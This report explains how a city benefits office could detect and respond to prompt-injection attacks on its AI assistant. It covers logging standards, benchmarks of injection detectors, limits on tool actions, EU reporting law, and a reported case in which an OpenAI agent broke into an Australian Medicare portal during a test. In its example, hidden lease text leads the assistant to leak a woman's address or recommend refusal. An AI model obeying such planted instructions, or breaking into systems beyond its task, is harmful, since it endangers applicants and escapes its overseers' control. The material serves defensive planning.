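The European Committee for Standardization (CEN) is preparing a standard on logging, prEN 18229-1. It is the first part of CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, which went out for comment in May 2026. CEN plans to publish the final version in May 2027, and the text may change before then. The standard is written mainly for providers, but deployers can use it to decide what to ask for.

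The draft would require a high-risk system to record events automatically throughout its life. One stated purpose is to let deployers monitor how the system operates. Events include changes in inputs, accuracy, data quality and security status, as well as expected changes that do not happen. Records of missing changes are useful to the benefits office because they would cover a refusal letter that no caseworker approved beforehand, or a day when the filter that normally checks hundreds of documents records nothing.

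The draft defines traceability as the ability to reconstruct from the logs how the system was functioning, well enough for an authority or the provider to verify that it matched the version on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. A log could meet that definition and still be of little use to the woman, because the assistant was running the released version and doing the kind of work the provider intended when it posted her address. The office needs a more specific kind of traceability, the ability to start from one letter and find every document that influenced it.

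A companion draft, CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), comes closer to this. It is the European edition of an international draft on AI logging, and would require links between log entries where they are necessary to manage risk and technically feasible. It lists a potential attack among the triggers for making an entry, and gives the example of logging more often during a cyberattack. Providers would also have to explain and justify how they decide which events to log. The office could ask for that explanation now. There is now a later version of the companion draft, according to DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), the German standards body's entry for the project.

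### Ways of noticing an attack

| Method | Catches | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules on actions | Forbidden actions, however the attacker words the instruction | Harm done through permitted actions, such as a wrong recommendation |
| Planted marker data | Wide searches and bulk copying | An attack on one chosen person |
| Classifiers that score documents | Instructions like those in their training data | Unfamiliar attacks, and forged figures that contain no instruction |
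| Patterns across cases | Repeated use of one trick or one stolen login | A single attack |
| Reports from outsiders | Faults that nobody at the office thought of | Harm that the victim cannot see |

A fixed rule might raise an alarm when the assistant searches for a file unrelated to the claim, or when a letter contains an address that is not on the applicant's file. Rules that look for suspicious words and phrases are much weaker. Shire and Kim (2026), in *PIDS-Bench*, tested a detector of this kind. It caught 3.5% of attacks but flagged 22.9% of a set of harmless prompts chosen because they resemble attacks or discuss security.

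Marker data is information that should never appear in any output. The office could put 50 files for invented applicants among the 75,000 it receives in a year, and raise an alarm if anybody opens one. An intruder who copied 5,000 files at random would have about a 97% chance of taking at least one of the 50. Someone going through McHire's applicant records by number would also soon have reached a marker. Markers would not catch the man looking for his former partner, because he wants only her file. The invented files must contain nothing that the assistant could use as evidence in a real claim, and the office must leave them out of its statistics. Few staff should know the invented names, because a dishonest caseworker who knew them would avoid those files.

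Comparing cases can reveal an attack that looks ordinary in any single case. Suppose a landlord hides text in the leases of twelve tenants, and the office refuses nine of them. At the normal refusal rate of 20%, nine or more refusals would happen by chance about once in 16,000 groups of twelve. But the refusals may have an honest explanation, such as rents above the limit the office will pay, so the figure is only grounds for reading the leases. The method also needs several victims to work, so it would not have revealed an attack on a single tenant.

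Independent researchers, rather than the owners' own monitoring, found several of the best-known flaws: those in the EchoLeak, McHire and Comet cases. Reports from outsiders can arrive late or go to the wrong team. One participant in NIST's workshops did not know where to report a model's behaviour, as opposed to an ordinary security flaw. The office can avoid this by publishing a single address for both and having its own staff sort the reports.

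There are few published cases of monitoring catching an attack on a working AI system. The nearest examples are the test incidents of 2026, which the UK AI Security Institute noticed through outgoing data and Anthropic noticed through stored records. In those incidents, models attacked outsiders, so they provide little evidence of how often a deployer would notice a hostile lease.

### How well detectors perform

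Many products offer a small classifier that scans each document before it reaches the language model and estimates the probability that it contains an injected instruction. If the score exceeds a threshold, the software blocks the document or alerts somebody. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also causes more false alarms.

Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, tested fifteen such detectors on the kind of text an AI agent receives from its tools. He used two simulated environments: AgentDojo, which covers office work, travel, banking and messaging, and τ-bench, which covers customer service for a shop and an airline. He ran the correct sequence of tool calls for each task without a language model, so he knew the resulting text was harmless. He then planted attacks, repeated the calls and labelled any text that had changed as hostile. He also used BIPIA, an older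 collection of emails, tables and programming answers with planted instructions.

The table gives results for five detectors. The false-alarm figures use each detector's ordinary setting. For the detection figures, Liu set the threshold so that 1% of harmless text in that collection raised an alarm.

| Detector | False alarms, AgentDojo | Attacks caught, AgentDojo | Attacks caught, τ-bench | Attacks caught, BIPIA |
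|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 29.5% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 30.1% | 0.5% | 10.1% | 0.7% |
| Prismor | 6.5% | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
| Meta's Prompt Guard 2 (larger version) | 0.6% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |

A buyer who relied on BIPIA would have chosen PIGuard, which missed nearly everything in AgentDojo. PIGuard's developers had trained it on 1,116 examples from BIPIA. Its training data also included most of the attack instructions that Liu used in τ-bench, though as short prompts rather than inside tool results. This did not help, as PIGuard caught 52.1% of the instructions in its training data and 55.8% of the others. Liu concludes that detectors work on text whose form resembles their training examples. He found no overlap between Horizon-Labs's training data and any of the three collections, but its developers had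 trained it on the kind of text that agents read.

False alarms were easier to predict. A detector that raised many in one simulated environment usually raised many in the other, but its false alarm rate on ordinary prose was a poor predictor of either. ProtectAI v2 flagged 1.2% of business emails but 30.1% of AgentDojo's harmless tool results. Since a task often involves several results, the detector would have interrupted 69.1% of the tasks. PIGuard gave its highest score to a message that said only that a password had been updated.

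Detection also depends on the attacker's goal. Liu asked two general language models whether a piece of text was trying to make the assistant do something the user had not requested. At a 1% false alarm rate, one model caught over 60% of the attacks on BIPIA's programming tasks, but only 1% of attacks that changed how the assistant answered the user's own question. Liu thinks this may be partly because his question asked about actions. The benefits office's detector might therefore catch "send her address" but miss "recommend refusal", so it should be tested on both kinds of attack.

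Liu's detection figures are upper bounds. All the attacks came from public collections, and an attacker who can practise on the detector would evade it more often. He also set each threshold on the same harmless text he used for the test, which a deployer cannot do with documents it has not yet received. Real leases and payslips are messier than simulated records, so the figures could change a good deal in practice.

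Shire and Kim looked more closely at false alarms. Their best detector had an F1 score above 0.98 (F1 combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are real), but it flagged 31.4% of harmless security-related prompts taken from public collections. Adjusting the detection threshold did not solve the problem. Extra training on harmless examples written for the purpose cut false alarms on similar examples from 48.1% to 0.1%, but on the public prompts only from 31.4% to 31.0%.

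Two of Shire and Kim's simpler detectors also wrongly flagged about 25% of harmless legal text, though one detector's rate varied widely between training runs. The benefits office receives tenancy agreements and court letters, so this could affect many honest applicants. Shire and Kim tested only English text, so their results do not show whether applicants who write in another language would face more false alarms.

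A deployer should measure both false alarms and missed attacks on a large enough sample of its own documents. *PVDetector* (2026), a detector for single-purpose assistants, set its threshold on 100 harmless queries to keep false alarms at or below 1%. However, one false alarm in 100 is consistent with a true rate of nearly 5%. With ten in 1,000, the 95% interval is about 0.5% to 1.8%, which is narrow enough to plan staffing. Hostile examples need equal care, and *Confidently Wrong* (2026) points out that a test for indirect injection must put the instruction inside a document, because that is how it arrives.

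*Confidently Wrong* is mainly about another danger, in which a detector gives a real attack a very low score and the rest of the system treats the score as evidence of safety. The benefits office would make this mistake if it let caseworkers skip the original documents whenever the score was low.

### Why most alarms are false

Suppose applicants send the office 10,000 documents a month, of which five are hostile. A detector catches 90% of hostile documents and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. The number of alarms is:

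5 × 0.9 + 9,995 × 0.01 ≈ 4.5 + 100 ≈ 104

Only four or five of the 104 alarms are real, so about 96% are false. This happens despite the detector's small error rates because harmless documents outnumber hostile ones by about 2,000 to one. The figure of five hostile applications a month is a guess. At the earlier estimate of 150 a year, or about 12 a month, one alarm in ten would be real.

Shire and Kim calculated the same effect from their measured error rates. When one input in ten was an attack, 89.3% of their best detector's alarms were real, as were 81.3% of another detector's. When one in 1,000 was an attack, the figures fell to 7.0% and 3.8%. At the office's rate of one in 2,000, they would fall by roughly half.

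If a caseworker needs 15 minutes to check an alarm, 104 alarms take 26 hours a month, or five alarms each working day. That is manageable, but it depends heavily on the 1% false-alarm rate. *Securing AI Agents Against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) reports a rate of 5.7% for a set of combined defences, mostly on harmless text that reads like instructions. At that rate the office would have about 570 alarms a month, close to a full-time job. At the 30% that Liu measured for two detectors, it would have about 3,000, enough work for nearly five people.

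The person checking would also see about 22 false alarms for every real one, and may start to dismiss alarms without reading them. The office can test for this by adding an invented application with a known hostile document to her queue each week. False alarms also affect applicants. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) warns that a detector with acceptable overall accuracy may still be unfit for use if it blocks too much legitimate work. If the office held every flagged application until somebody checked it, 100 honest people a month would wait for their money.

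### Why limits on actions do more

A detector helps only if somebody acts on the alarm in time. If the assistant posts letters in the evening and a caseworker reads the alarms the next morning, the woman's address will already have been sent. The detector would also miss about one hostile document every two months, and more if its real performance is closer to Liu's figures.

When the search tool opens only files linked to the current claim, none of the five hostile documents can make it retrieve an unrelated person's address, whether or not the detector notices them. This limit needs no staff or threshold, and it delays few honest applicants. If the office can't afford both, such limits are therefore a better use of its money than a detector.

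A limit also produces better alarms, because each refused action suggests that something odd has happened. In the tests, hostile leases often made the assistant try to open the woman's file, while leases without hidden text never did in 200 runs. If honest applications almost never cause a refused search, somebody should review every refusal. But with only 200 runs, the true rate of false alarms could still be as high as about 1.5%, or around 95 a month from 6,300 applications. The office should count refusals for a few weeks before it decides how to staff the reviews.

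Limits on the assistant cannot prevent attacks that change its recommendation, because recommending refusal is part of its job. The office still needs detection and human review for these attacks, and it can combine them to save time. If the office refuses a fifth of applications, only about 20 of the 100 false alarms each month will be on applications where the assistant recommends refusal. A second caseworker could check alarms on those applications first, because a wrong refusal denies money to somebody who may have done nothing wrong. Alarms on recommended grants can wait a day, because a wrongly recommended grant mostly costs the city.

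### Logs and privacy

A complete log of the lease attack would contain the woman's address, the man's lease and anything else the assistant read, perhaps a doctor's letter about a child. The office would be making a second copy of its most sensitive files to protect the people in them. Such copies can leak, as when 302.ai left more than 144,000 chat logs open to the public. Most of the people in the office's logs would never have applied for anything or known that the logs existed.

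Masking replaces names and addresses with codes. If the same person always gets the same code, an investigator can still see that the assistant opened a file belonging to somebody other than the applicant. But masking can destroy evidence, since the name in the hidden instruction shows whom the attacker was looking for. The office could keep the list that links codes to names separately and consult it only during an investigation. Codes do not make the log anonymous. Rao and colleagues cite research showing that times and details of activity can help identify a person whose name does not appear.

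Organisations can often avoid copying a document into the log. They can record the case number and a digital fingerprint of the file, which would reveal any later change, and leave the file in the case system under the usual access rules. This works only while the case system keeps the file. The log would also need to include the extracted text wherever it differs from what a person sees on the page, because that difference is often the attack.

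Keeping logs for a short time limits how much a thief can take, but it can also remove the proof that a victim needs. EU law sets a general minimum of six months. For irreversible harm, CEN's draft would require the provider to keep logs until somebody can identify the harm and attribute it. In August 2026, Anthropic discovered an incident from January, and logs kept for only six months might already have been deleted by then. The benefits office could keep full entries for six months and then delete the text, retaining only times, versions, case numbers, tool calls and approvals. Two years later, the remaining record would still show that the assistant had opened the woman's file during the man's application.

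The longer the log is kept, the more important it is to restrict access to it. Caseworkers have no need to search it, and a dishonest one could use it to read about a neighbour. Two people should have to agree before anyone opens full entries, and the system should record each access in a way that neither of them can alter. The provider's engineers can usually find a fault from the masked version. When they need more, the law may prevent the office from sharing it, because activity logs can contain personal data that an organisation may not share without consent, as Rao and colleagues note. The office and the provider should therefore agree in their contract, before any attack, what each may see during an investigation and on what legal basis.

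## Responding to an incident and telling those affected

When the benefits office learns that something has gone wrong with its assistant, it has to decide whether it is dealing with a vulnerability, a near miss or an incident, because that affects whom it must tell and how quickly. A vulnerability is a weakness that could lead to harm, whether or not it ever has, such as a search tool that can open every applicant's file. A near miss is an event in which something goes wrong but a control or luck prevents the harm, as when a clerk notices a stranger's address in a letter before posting it. An incident is an event in which the system harms somebody or violates an objective.

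The AI Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to one of four kinds of harm, which Springlex's *Article 73 Reporting of serious incidents* lists:

- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment.

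Suppose the assistant misreads a new payslip layout and recommends refusing an eligible woman's claim. A caseworker agrees, the woman appeals, and six weeks later the office reverses the decision and pays what it owes her. This would have been a near miss if the caseworker had caught the mistake, but the refusal went out, so it was an incident even though the appeal succeeded. She spent six weeks without the money and may have borrowed at high interest to pay the rent. If the office closes the case once it has paid her, the assistant will go on misreading other people's payslips.

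It is less clear whether this was a serious incident. If she stopped buying medicine and ended up in hospital, the assistant may have indirectly caused serious harm to her health, even though a caseworker approved the refusal. If the assistant treated her worse because of her ethnic origin, the refusal may have breached EU equality law. A misreading that cost her only some interest probably caused none of the four harms. *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act* (2024) describes the difficulty of judging this threshold consistently as a key problem with the rules. The office should report when in doubt, because a missing report may leave other cities using an assistant with the same fault, while an unnecessary one takes a few hours of staff time.

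### The first three days at the benefits office

Suppose a woman calls the office to say that her former partner came to her new home at the weekend, holding a letter from the office that contained her address. The clerk first asks whether she is safe and helps her reach the police and a domestic violence service. He also asks for a safe way to contact her, because her former partner may see anything the office posts to her home. Then he calls the person responsible for investigating alarms.

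By half past nine, that person has to decide how much to switch off. Switching off only the letter tool would stop further leaks, but the assistant would still make recommendations that hidden text may have influenced. She doesn't know the cause yet, so she records the current settings and suspends the whole assistant.

By ten, she has phoned the provider and asked it to stop deleting logs automatically and to hold back updates. Before its engineers repair the search tool, they should copy the logs, the text extracted from the man's documents, and the exact versions of the model, instructions and filters. Repairing the tool first could destroy the evidence of how the leak happened.

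The caseworkers meanwhile return to manual work. Suppose an application takes them 15 minutes with the assistant and 45 without it. The day's 300 applications would then take 225 hours instead of 75, so the office would need 30 caseworkers instead of ten. With ten, it could decide only 100 applications a day, and the queue would grow by 200 a day. The caseworkers should start with people who face eviction or have no money for food. The office could make small provisional payments to other applicants if rules for such payments are already in place.

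In the afternoon, staff look for other people the fault has affected. If the search tool has had its current permissions for eight weeks, they have 12,000 applications to check. Software can quickly find every search that went outside the claim being handled and every letter containing an address that isn't on the applicant's file, whereas reading the letters by hand at two minutes each would take 400 hours. Staff also look up every case in which the assistant read one of the man's documents. They find that it read his lease three weeks ago when it recommended refusing the woman's grant.

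On Tuesday, a caseworker who has not seen the recommendation decides her claim again, and the office pays the arrears without waiting for an appeal. It also corrects the record with any other department that relied on the refusal. It can't undo the disclosure of her address, so it should offer practical help, such as emergency housing. Someone phones her to explain what happened, what the man learned, and whom she can call with questions. The office contacts anyone else whose details went to a stranger in the same way.

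By Wednesday, the provider may have a fix ready to test on the copy. The office should run the retests described earlier before it switches the assistant back on. At first, the assistant could just make recommendations and leave staff to send the letters.

All of this goes much faster if people have practised it. Cyber Daily reports that the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, which includes Britain and the United States, advise organisations to test response plans in advance and concentrate on containing a breach quickly. A rehearsal might show that only one employee knows how to suspend the assistant, or that nobody answers the provider's emergency number after 5 p.m.

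### Whom the law requires the office to tell

Two sets of EU rules could apply to the leaked address. The AI Act governs reports about the system, and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) governs breaches of personal data. A report under one law doesn't replace a report under the other, as the compliance site Agent Liability EU points out.

| Rule | Who must act | Whom they tell | When | Does it reach the harmed person? |
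|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 26(5): use as instructed may endanger health, safety or rights | Deployer, which must also suspend use | Provider or distributor, and the market surveillance authority | Without undue delay | No |
| AI Act, Article 26(5): serious incident | Deployer | Provider first, then the importer or distributor and the authorities | Immediately | No |
| AI Act, Article 73: serious incident | Provider | Market surveillance authority where the incident happened | Once a causal link is at least reasonably likely, and within 15 days at most | No |
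| GDPR, Article 33: breach of personal data, unless a risk to people is unlikely | The organisation responsible for the data, here the office | Data protection authority | Within 72 hours where feasible | No |
| GDPR, Article 34: breach likely to put people at high risk | The same organisation | The people whose data is affected | Without undue delay | Yes |

The provider's limit falls to ten days if somebody has died, and to two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement. A widespread infringement is, broadly, unlawful conduct that harms people in several EU countries. According to the European Commission's *Article 73* page, these periods start when the provider "or, where applicable, the deployer" becomes aware of the incident. If a deployer takes ten days to decide whether to call its provider, most of the time available for the report may therefore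 have passed.

Article 73 allows an incomplete first report, so nobody has to wait for all the facts before reporting. After reporting, the provider must investigate, assess the risk and correct the fault. It must also tell the authorities before it alters the system in a way that could affect a later inquiry into the cause. The authority has seven days from receiving the report to take appropriate measures.

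According to the law firm Freshfields, under the Commission's draft guidance a deployer can treat a provider as unreachable if it does not reply within 24 hours, and the provider's obligations then apply to the deployer. If the woman had called at five on a Friday and the provider had closed for the weekend, the office would have been responsible for the Article 73 report from Saturday evening. A small office is unlikely to have anyone on duty who knows how to write one, so it should keep a draft form and the authority's contact details ready.

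Some deployers will see fewer reports under the AI Act. Latham & Watkins, another law firm, notes that where equivalent EU reporting rules already cover a sector, such as critical infrastructure, Article 73 requires providers to report only breaches of fundamental rights. The same limit applies to AI in medical devices, so a hospital would report most other harm through the channels it already uses for devices.

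Only the GDPR's notice to individuals reaches the people harmed, and it covers only some of those the assistant can harm. The woman whose address leaked would receive one because the leak put her in danger. The woman with the misread payslip, who found out by appealing, probably would not, since nobody lost, altered or disclosed her data. Other applicants whose payslips the assistant misread may have accepted their refusals, and neither law requires the office to tell them about the fault. The office should make its own rule that everyone whose decision the fault affected receives a new decision and an explanation without having to ask.

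### The Medicare portal in Australia

An incident in Australia shows how late notice can harm the affected organisation. On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into the Medicare statistics portal of Services Australia, the agency that runs the public health insurance scheme. In an internal test, OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the agent first failed to get non-public data from another Australian agency, then found a way to run commands on the portal's server without a password. It read parts of internal program files and created a small test file. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent reached patients' records.

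OpenAI's security team had documented the intrusion by OpenAI's agent by 12 August, about 54 days after it happened. On 10 September, 29 days later, the team emailed a Services Australia address meant for tip-offs from the public. Staff checked that inbox once a day and saw the message almost 36 hours after it was sent. They confirmed the flaw on 15 September with help from their penetration testers. The Prime Minister's office heard nine days after the email and, by Australian dates, 92 days after the intrusion.

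During those 29 days, OpenAI knew of a hole in a government server that the server's owner did not know about. According to *Australia plans AI safety regulator after OpenAI agent breach* (Stanciuc, 2026), Tony Burke, the minister for cybersecurity, says AI has cut the time needed to exploit a flaw from about two and a half years to about ten hours. If that is even roughly right, another attacker had ample time to use the same hole. The government says it has seen no sign of a broader compromise. People who use the statistics have lost the portal. 24-ore's *Australia forcon mbikëqyrjen e inteligjencës artificiale* reports that the government has shut it down permanently and is moving the public data to another site. If the files had contained patients' records, those patients would have spent twelve weeks unable to protect themselves.

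OpenAI attributed the delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. OpenAI could have sent a short warning in August and the details later, although checking does take time and a false alarm wastes the recipient's time. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, accepted this at a parliamentary hearing on 6 October, saying the company had learned that "it is better to inform, even with partial information", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026). He also told the hearing that new real-time monitoring had let OpenAI notify the state of New South Wales of another intrusion within 48 hours, according to Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026).

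Services Australia was also poorly prepared to receive the warning. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the Prime Minister, Anthony Albanese, wanted investigators to find out why the government's own systems had missed the breach. According to CyberMaterial, an earlier audit had found the agency's arrangements for managing cyber incidents only "partly effective". The benefits office could easily repeat the mistake with the inbox. Somebody needs to check its address for reporting flaws throughout the day, and an automatic reply needs to give a telephone number for urgent cases.

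On 10 November, Albanese accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review and announced a regulator that could impose large fines. He said that AI companies would have to report serious incidents, but the review recommended only that the government "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026). The government plans legislation for 2027. The announced duty falls on AI companies, so an agency whose purchased assistant wrongly refuses a claim might still not have to report it.

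### Whether to publish, and what the databases miss

Publishing an incident can prompt other organisations to look for the same failure, as OpenAI's July disclosure prompted Anthropic to do. It can also reach affected people whom the office cannot identify. If the office announced that the assistant had misread a certain type of payslip between March and May, people refused in those months could come forward.

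Organisations that choose what to publish tend to leave out information. In a letter to OpenAI, US congressman Casar complains that the company acknowledged earlier incidents in May and June but declined to describe them or say how many there were. The Australian government released its review's recommendations but not its findings, according to Bot Mutiny.

A detailed account of an incident, however, could teach attackers to exploit the same assistant in cities that have not yet fixed it. In a small city, neighbours may recognise a woman from a report that her former partner obtained her address. Fear of punishment may also discourage staff and companies from admitting mistakes. Australia is considering a criminal offence of "failure to prevent", which could make companies more careful but also less frank.

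Most of these objections concern when to publish and in how much detail. The office can tell the victims and the authorities immediately, then publish an account without identifying details after the provider has repaired every city's copy. It should set a publication deadline at the start, because a provider could otherwise delay publication indefinitely by saying repairs were still under way.

Public collections such as the AI Incident Database depend heavily on news reports, so they mostly contain events that somebody noticed, connected with AI and thought worth telling a journalist. At the earlier estimate of 15 wrong refusals and three appeals a week, the benefits office would wrongly refuse 750 people in 50 working weeks and hear from 150 of them. Perhaps one case would reach a newspaper, and near misses would almost never appear in these collections.

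The collections also rarely record how often people used a system without trouble. Ten entries might come from a thousand decisions or ten million, so a deployer can take test ideas from the entries but can't calculate a failure rate. Reports under Article 73 will fill only part of the gap, because the article doesn't require authorities to publish them and many wrong refusals won't count as serious incidents. The office should therefore keep its own register of incidents and near misses, and exchange it, without names, with other cities that use the same assistant.

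## What laws and standards require of deployers

No EU law requires all deployers to have their AI systems penetration-tested. The AI Act makes the provider responsible for a high-risk system's resistance to attack, and the deployer's own duties mostly concern how it uses the system. Data protection law requires the benefits office to test its security measures but lets it choose the test. A few sectors have stricter rules, and the strictest apply to large financial firms. The office could therefore comply with every applicable rule without knowing whether a lease can make its assistant post somebody else's address.

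### The provider's duties and the deployer's

The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the Act as it now stands. Article 15 requires a high-risk system to have a level of cybersecurity appropriate to the circumstances and the risks throughout its life. The Act sets no maximum attack success rate and Article 15 doesn't mention penetration tests, although a provider would struggle to show that its product is resilient without attacking it. Article 26 sets out the deployer's duties, which the table lists beside the provider's.

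| Matter | Provider | Deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Resistance to attack | Design the system to withstand attackers, with measures against poisoning, evasion and theft of confidential information where appropriate | Use the system according to its instructions |
| Testing | Have procedures for testing before, during and after development, and decide how often to test | No duty named |
| Human oversight | Build the system so that people can understand, override and stop it | Assign people with the competence, training, authority and support to oversee it |
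| Input data | Describe the data the system needs, where appropriate | Ensure that data under its control is relevant and sufficiently representative |
| Monitoring | Collect and review experience from customers' use | Monitor the system on the basis of the instructions, and inform the provider where relevant |
| Logs | Build in automatic logging, and keep the logs it controls | Keep the logs it controls for at least six months |

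Few of the deployer's duties have much to do with attacks. A lease containing a hidden instruction is still relevant to a housing claim, so an office that accepts it has probably met its duty on input data. The monitoring duty depends on the provider's instructions for use. If these only recommend watching for outages, the office can comply without ever looking for misuse.

The instructions are therefore worth reading before the office signs a contract. They must state the level of cybersecurity that the provider has tested and that customers can expect, along with any foreseeable circumstances that could lower it. The article that requires this doesn't entitle the office to the test report. If the instructions tell deployers to test their own settings before going live, an office that skips the test is not following them and is arguably in breach of Article 26. A provider could use such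 instructions to shift work and blame to its customers.

Public authorities also must not use a high-risk system that they find is missing from the EU's register. Before first using one, they must assess its effect on fundamental rights, describing who is likely to be affected, how they could be harmed, and what the authority will do if that happens. They must send the results to the market surveillance authority. Staff can complete this assessment without attacking the system, but it is a good place to record risks such as those from a former partner, or to a tenant whose landlord tampers with a lease. Once the authority has reported these risks to a regulator, it will find it harder to leave them out of its tests.

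### Testing under data protection law

The GDPR comes closest to a general testing duty. Article 32 requires organisations to protect personal data with measures appropriate to the risk, including, where appropriate, a process for regularly testing and evaluating how well those measures work. The duty already applies to the benefits office, and to the provider when it handles applicants' data on the office's behalf. An office whose assistant reads doctors' letters would struggle to argue that it needs no testing, but it might argue that an annual vulnerability scan is enough, even though a scan would miss the lease attack.

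Article 32 also supports the privacy objective better than the review objective. Suppose a hidden instruction leads the assistant to recommend refusing an eligible woman, but no record leaks or changes. The office has wronged her, yet it is unclear whether this counts as a failure to secure her data.

NIS2, the EU's directive on cybersecurity in important sectors, also requires the organisations it covers, including some cities, to have procedures for assessing whether their security measures work. Each country decides whether to include local authorities, so cities may have this duty in some countries but not in others.

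### When the office takes on the provider's duties

A deployer takes on a provider's duties if it rebrands a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or gives a high-risk purpose to a system that was not high-risk. It must then ensure that the system meets Article 15, prepare the technical documentation, and complete a conformity assessment. A city that builds its own assistant, or has one built and runs it under its own name, is the provider from the start, because the Act covers systems that an organisation puts into service for its own use.

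A city that only puts its crest on the assistant can agree in the contract that the software company keeps the provider's obligations, but the Act has no such exception for the other two cases.

A modification is substantial if the provider's original assessment did not foresee it and it either changes the system's purpose or affects its compliance with the Act. If the office's own technicians connected a tool that looks up applicants' relatives, that might well be a substantial modification, because the tool would give hidden instructions a new route to other people's files. Updating the local income limit would not be one if the provider designed the assistant to let customers set it. The instructions for use must list the changes the provider planned for, so the office can check them first.

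The definition could also cover a repair. Suppose the provider is slow to act and the office restricts the search tool on its own. The change makes applicants safer, but it affects how the system meets its security requirements. Treating the office as the provider for this would be perverse, and a regulator probably wouldn't, but the office should get the provider's written agreement first. If someone's safety is at risk in the meantime, the office can switch the tool off.

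### When the AI Act's duties begin

Articles 15, 25 and 26 do not apply yet. The 2026 amendment moved their start from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, which include benefits, employment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

According to Osborne Clarke's text, the rules apply to a high-risk system already in service before the relevant date only if its design later changes significantly. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. If the benefits office starts using its assistant in spring 2027 and nobody significantly changes it, the city could wait until that date to comply. It would decide about 200,000 applications between December 2027 and August 2030. A bank that introduced a loan-scoring system at the same time might never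 have to comply.

A recital in the Act treats a significant change as equivalent to a substantial modification, and replacing the language model could be such a change. This gives a provider a reason to describe updates as minor, or to postpone an update that would improve security. The office should rerun its tests after an update, however the provider describes it.

### What the standards add

The clearest instruction to deployers is in a voluntary standard, EN 304 223, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems*, which the European standards body ETSI adopted in December 2025. Under the standard, system operators (organisations responsible for deploying an AI system within their infrastructure or for maintaining it) "shall conduct testing" before deployment, with support from the developers. For security testing, operators and developers "should use" independent testers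 with skills relevant to their systems.

In standards, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation. An operator that claims to follow EN 304 223 must therefore test, but it may use its own staff. The standard doesn't require a penetration test or set a minimum number of attempts, so a brief check might satisfy the wording.

Other provisions would help the benefits office more. Developers should share the findings of their own tests, repeat security testing after a major update, and help operators evaluate changes, for example by giving them early access. Operators must log what the system and its users do, and should analyse the logs for signs of attack or drift. The standard is binding only where a contract or a law makes it so, but the office can write it into its contract with the provider.

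That contract should also name the system operator, because the definition includes firms that deploy AI for others as a paid service. If the software company runs the assistant on its own servers, the company and the benefits office could each assume that the other is the operator. The standard also defines affected people poorly. "End-users" are people who use the system, and "affected entities" are people and technologies "not directly affected" by an AI system or its decisions. An applicant whom the office refuses doesn't use the assistant and is directly affected, so neither definition, read literally, covers her. This is probably a drafting slip. A more serious weakness is that operators may choose their controls according to cost and their "corporate risk tolerance", so the benefits office could tolerate risks that fall on applicants.

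The other standard, prEN 18282, is a draft. CEN put it out for comment in May 2026 and warns that it may change and should not yet be called a European Standard. It is meant to help providers meet the security requirements of Article 15. If the EU publishes a reference to the finished standard in its Official Journal, a system that follows the standard will count as meeting the requirements it covers, unless someone shows otherwise. The draft has no such effect, and neither does EN 304 223, which refers to the AI Act mainly to explain its own terms.

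CEN intends prEN 18282 primarily for organisations that place high-risk systems on the market or put them into service, so most deployers would use it only to question their providers. Its testing chapter covers poisoning, adversarial inputs, attacks on confidentiality and red teaming. It also covers what testers should assume an attacker knows, what counts as passing, and which events in a system's life call for new tests. When a technique isn't reasonably attainable, the provider may use another if it justifies the choice in its technical documentation. A deployer could ask to see those justifications.

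The draft leaves out conventional cybersecurity, which CEN expects other standards to cover. It would therefore not address the two flaws that exposed McHire applicants' data, a guessable password and a missing permission check.

### Banks and medical devices

Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has required all but the smallest financial firms to test the systems that support their critical or important functions at least once a year. DORA lists penetration testing among the methods they can use. Supervisors also select firms, usually large ones, that must undergo threat-led penetration testing, normally at least every three years. In these tests, specialists study who is likely to attack the firm and how, and testers then imitate those attackers on the firm's live systems.

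A bank that uses AI to help decide on loans would probably have to include it in the annual tests, since lending is central to its business. But DORA mainly aims to keep financial firms running, so testers who can reach the payment system have no particular reason to upload a payslip with hidden text unless the bank puts that in the scope. The AI Act doesn't fill this gap, because the European Commission's text of Article 26 treats a financial firm as having met the monitoring duty if it follows the governance rules of financial services law. Protection for borrowers therefore depends largely on whether the bank considers them when planning the test.

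Under DORA, when a technology supplier supports a critical function, the financial firm's contract must oblige the supplier to cooperate in threat-led tests. If a test for one customer could disrupt the supplier's service to others, several financial firms can share a single test of that supplier. No comparable rule obliges the software company to let the benefits office's testers in, so the office has to negotiate their access.

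For medical devices, the duty falls on the manufacturer. The EU's Medical Device Regulation requires it to develop software according to the state of the art, including information security, and to verify and validate the result. Official guidance on the regulation lists penetration testing as one possible method. The manufacturer must also tell hospitals what security their networks need. In the United States, makers of connected devices have had to show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) since 2023 how they will deal with security flaws, and FDA guidance recommends submitting penetration test reports.

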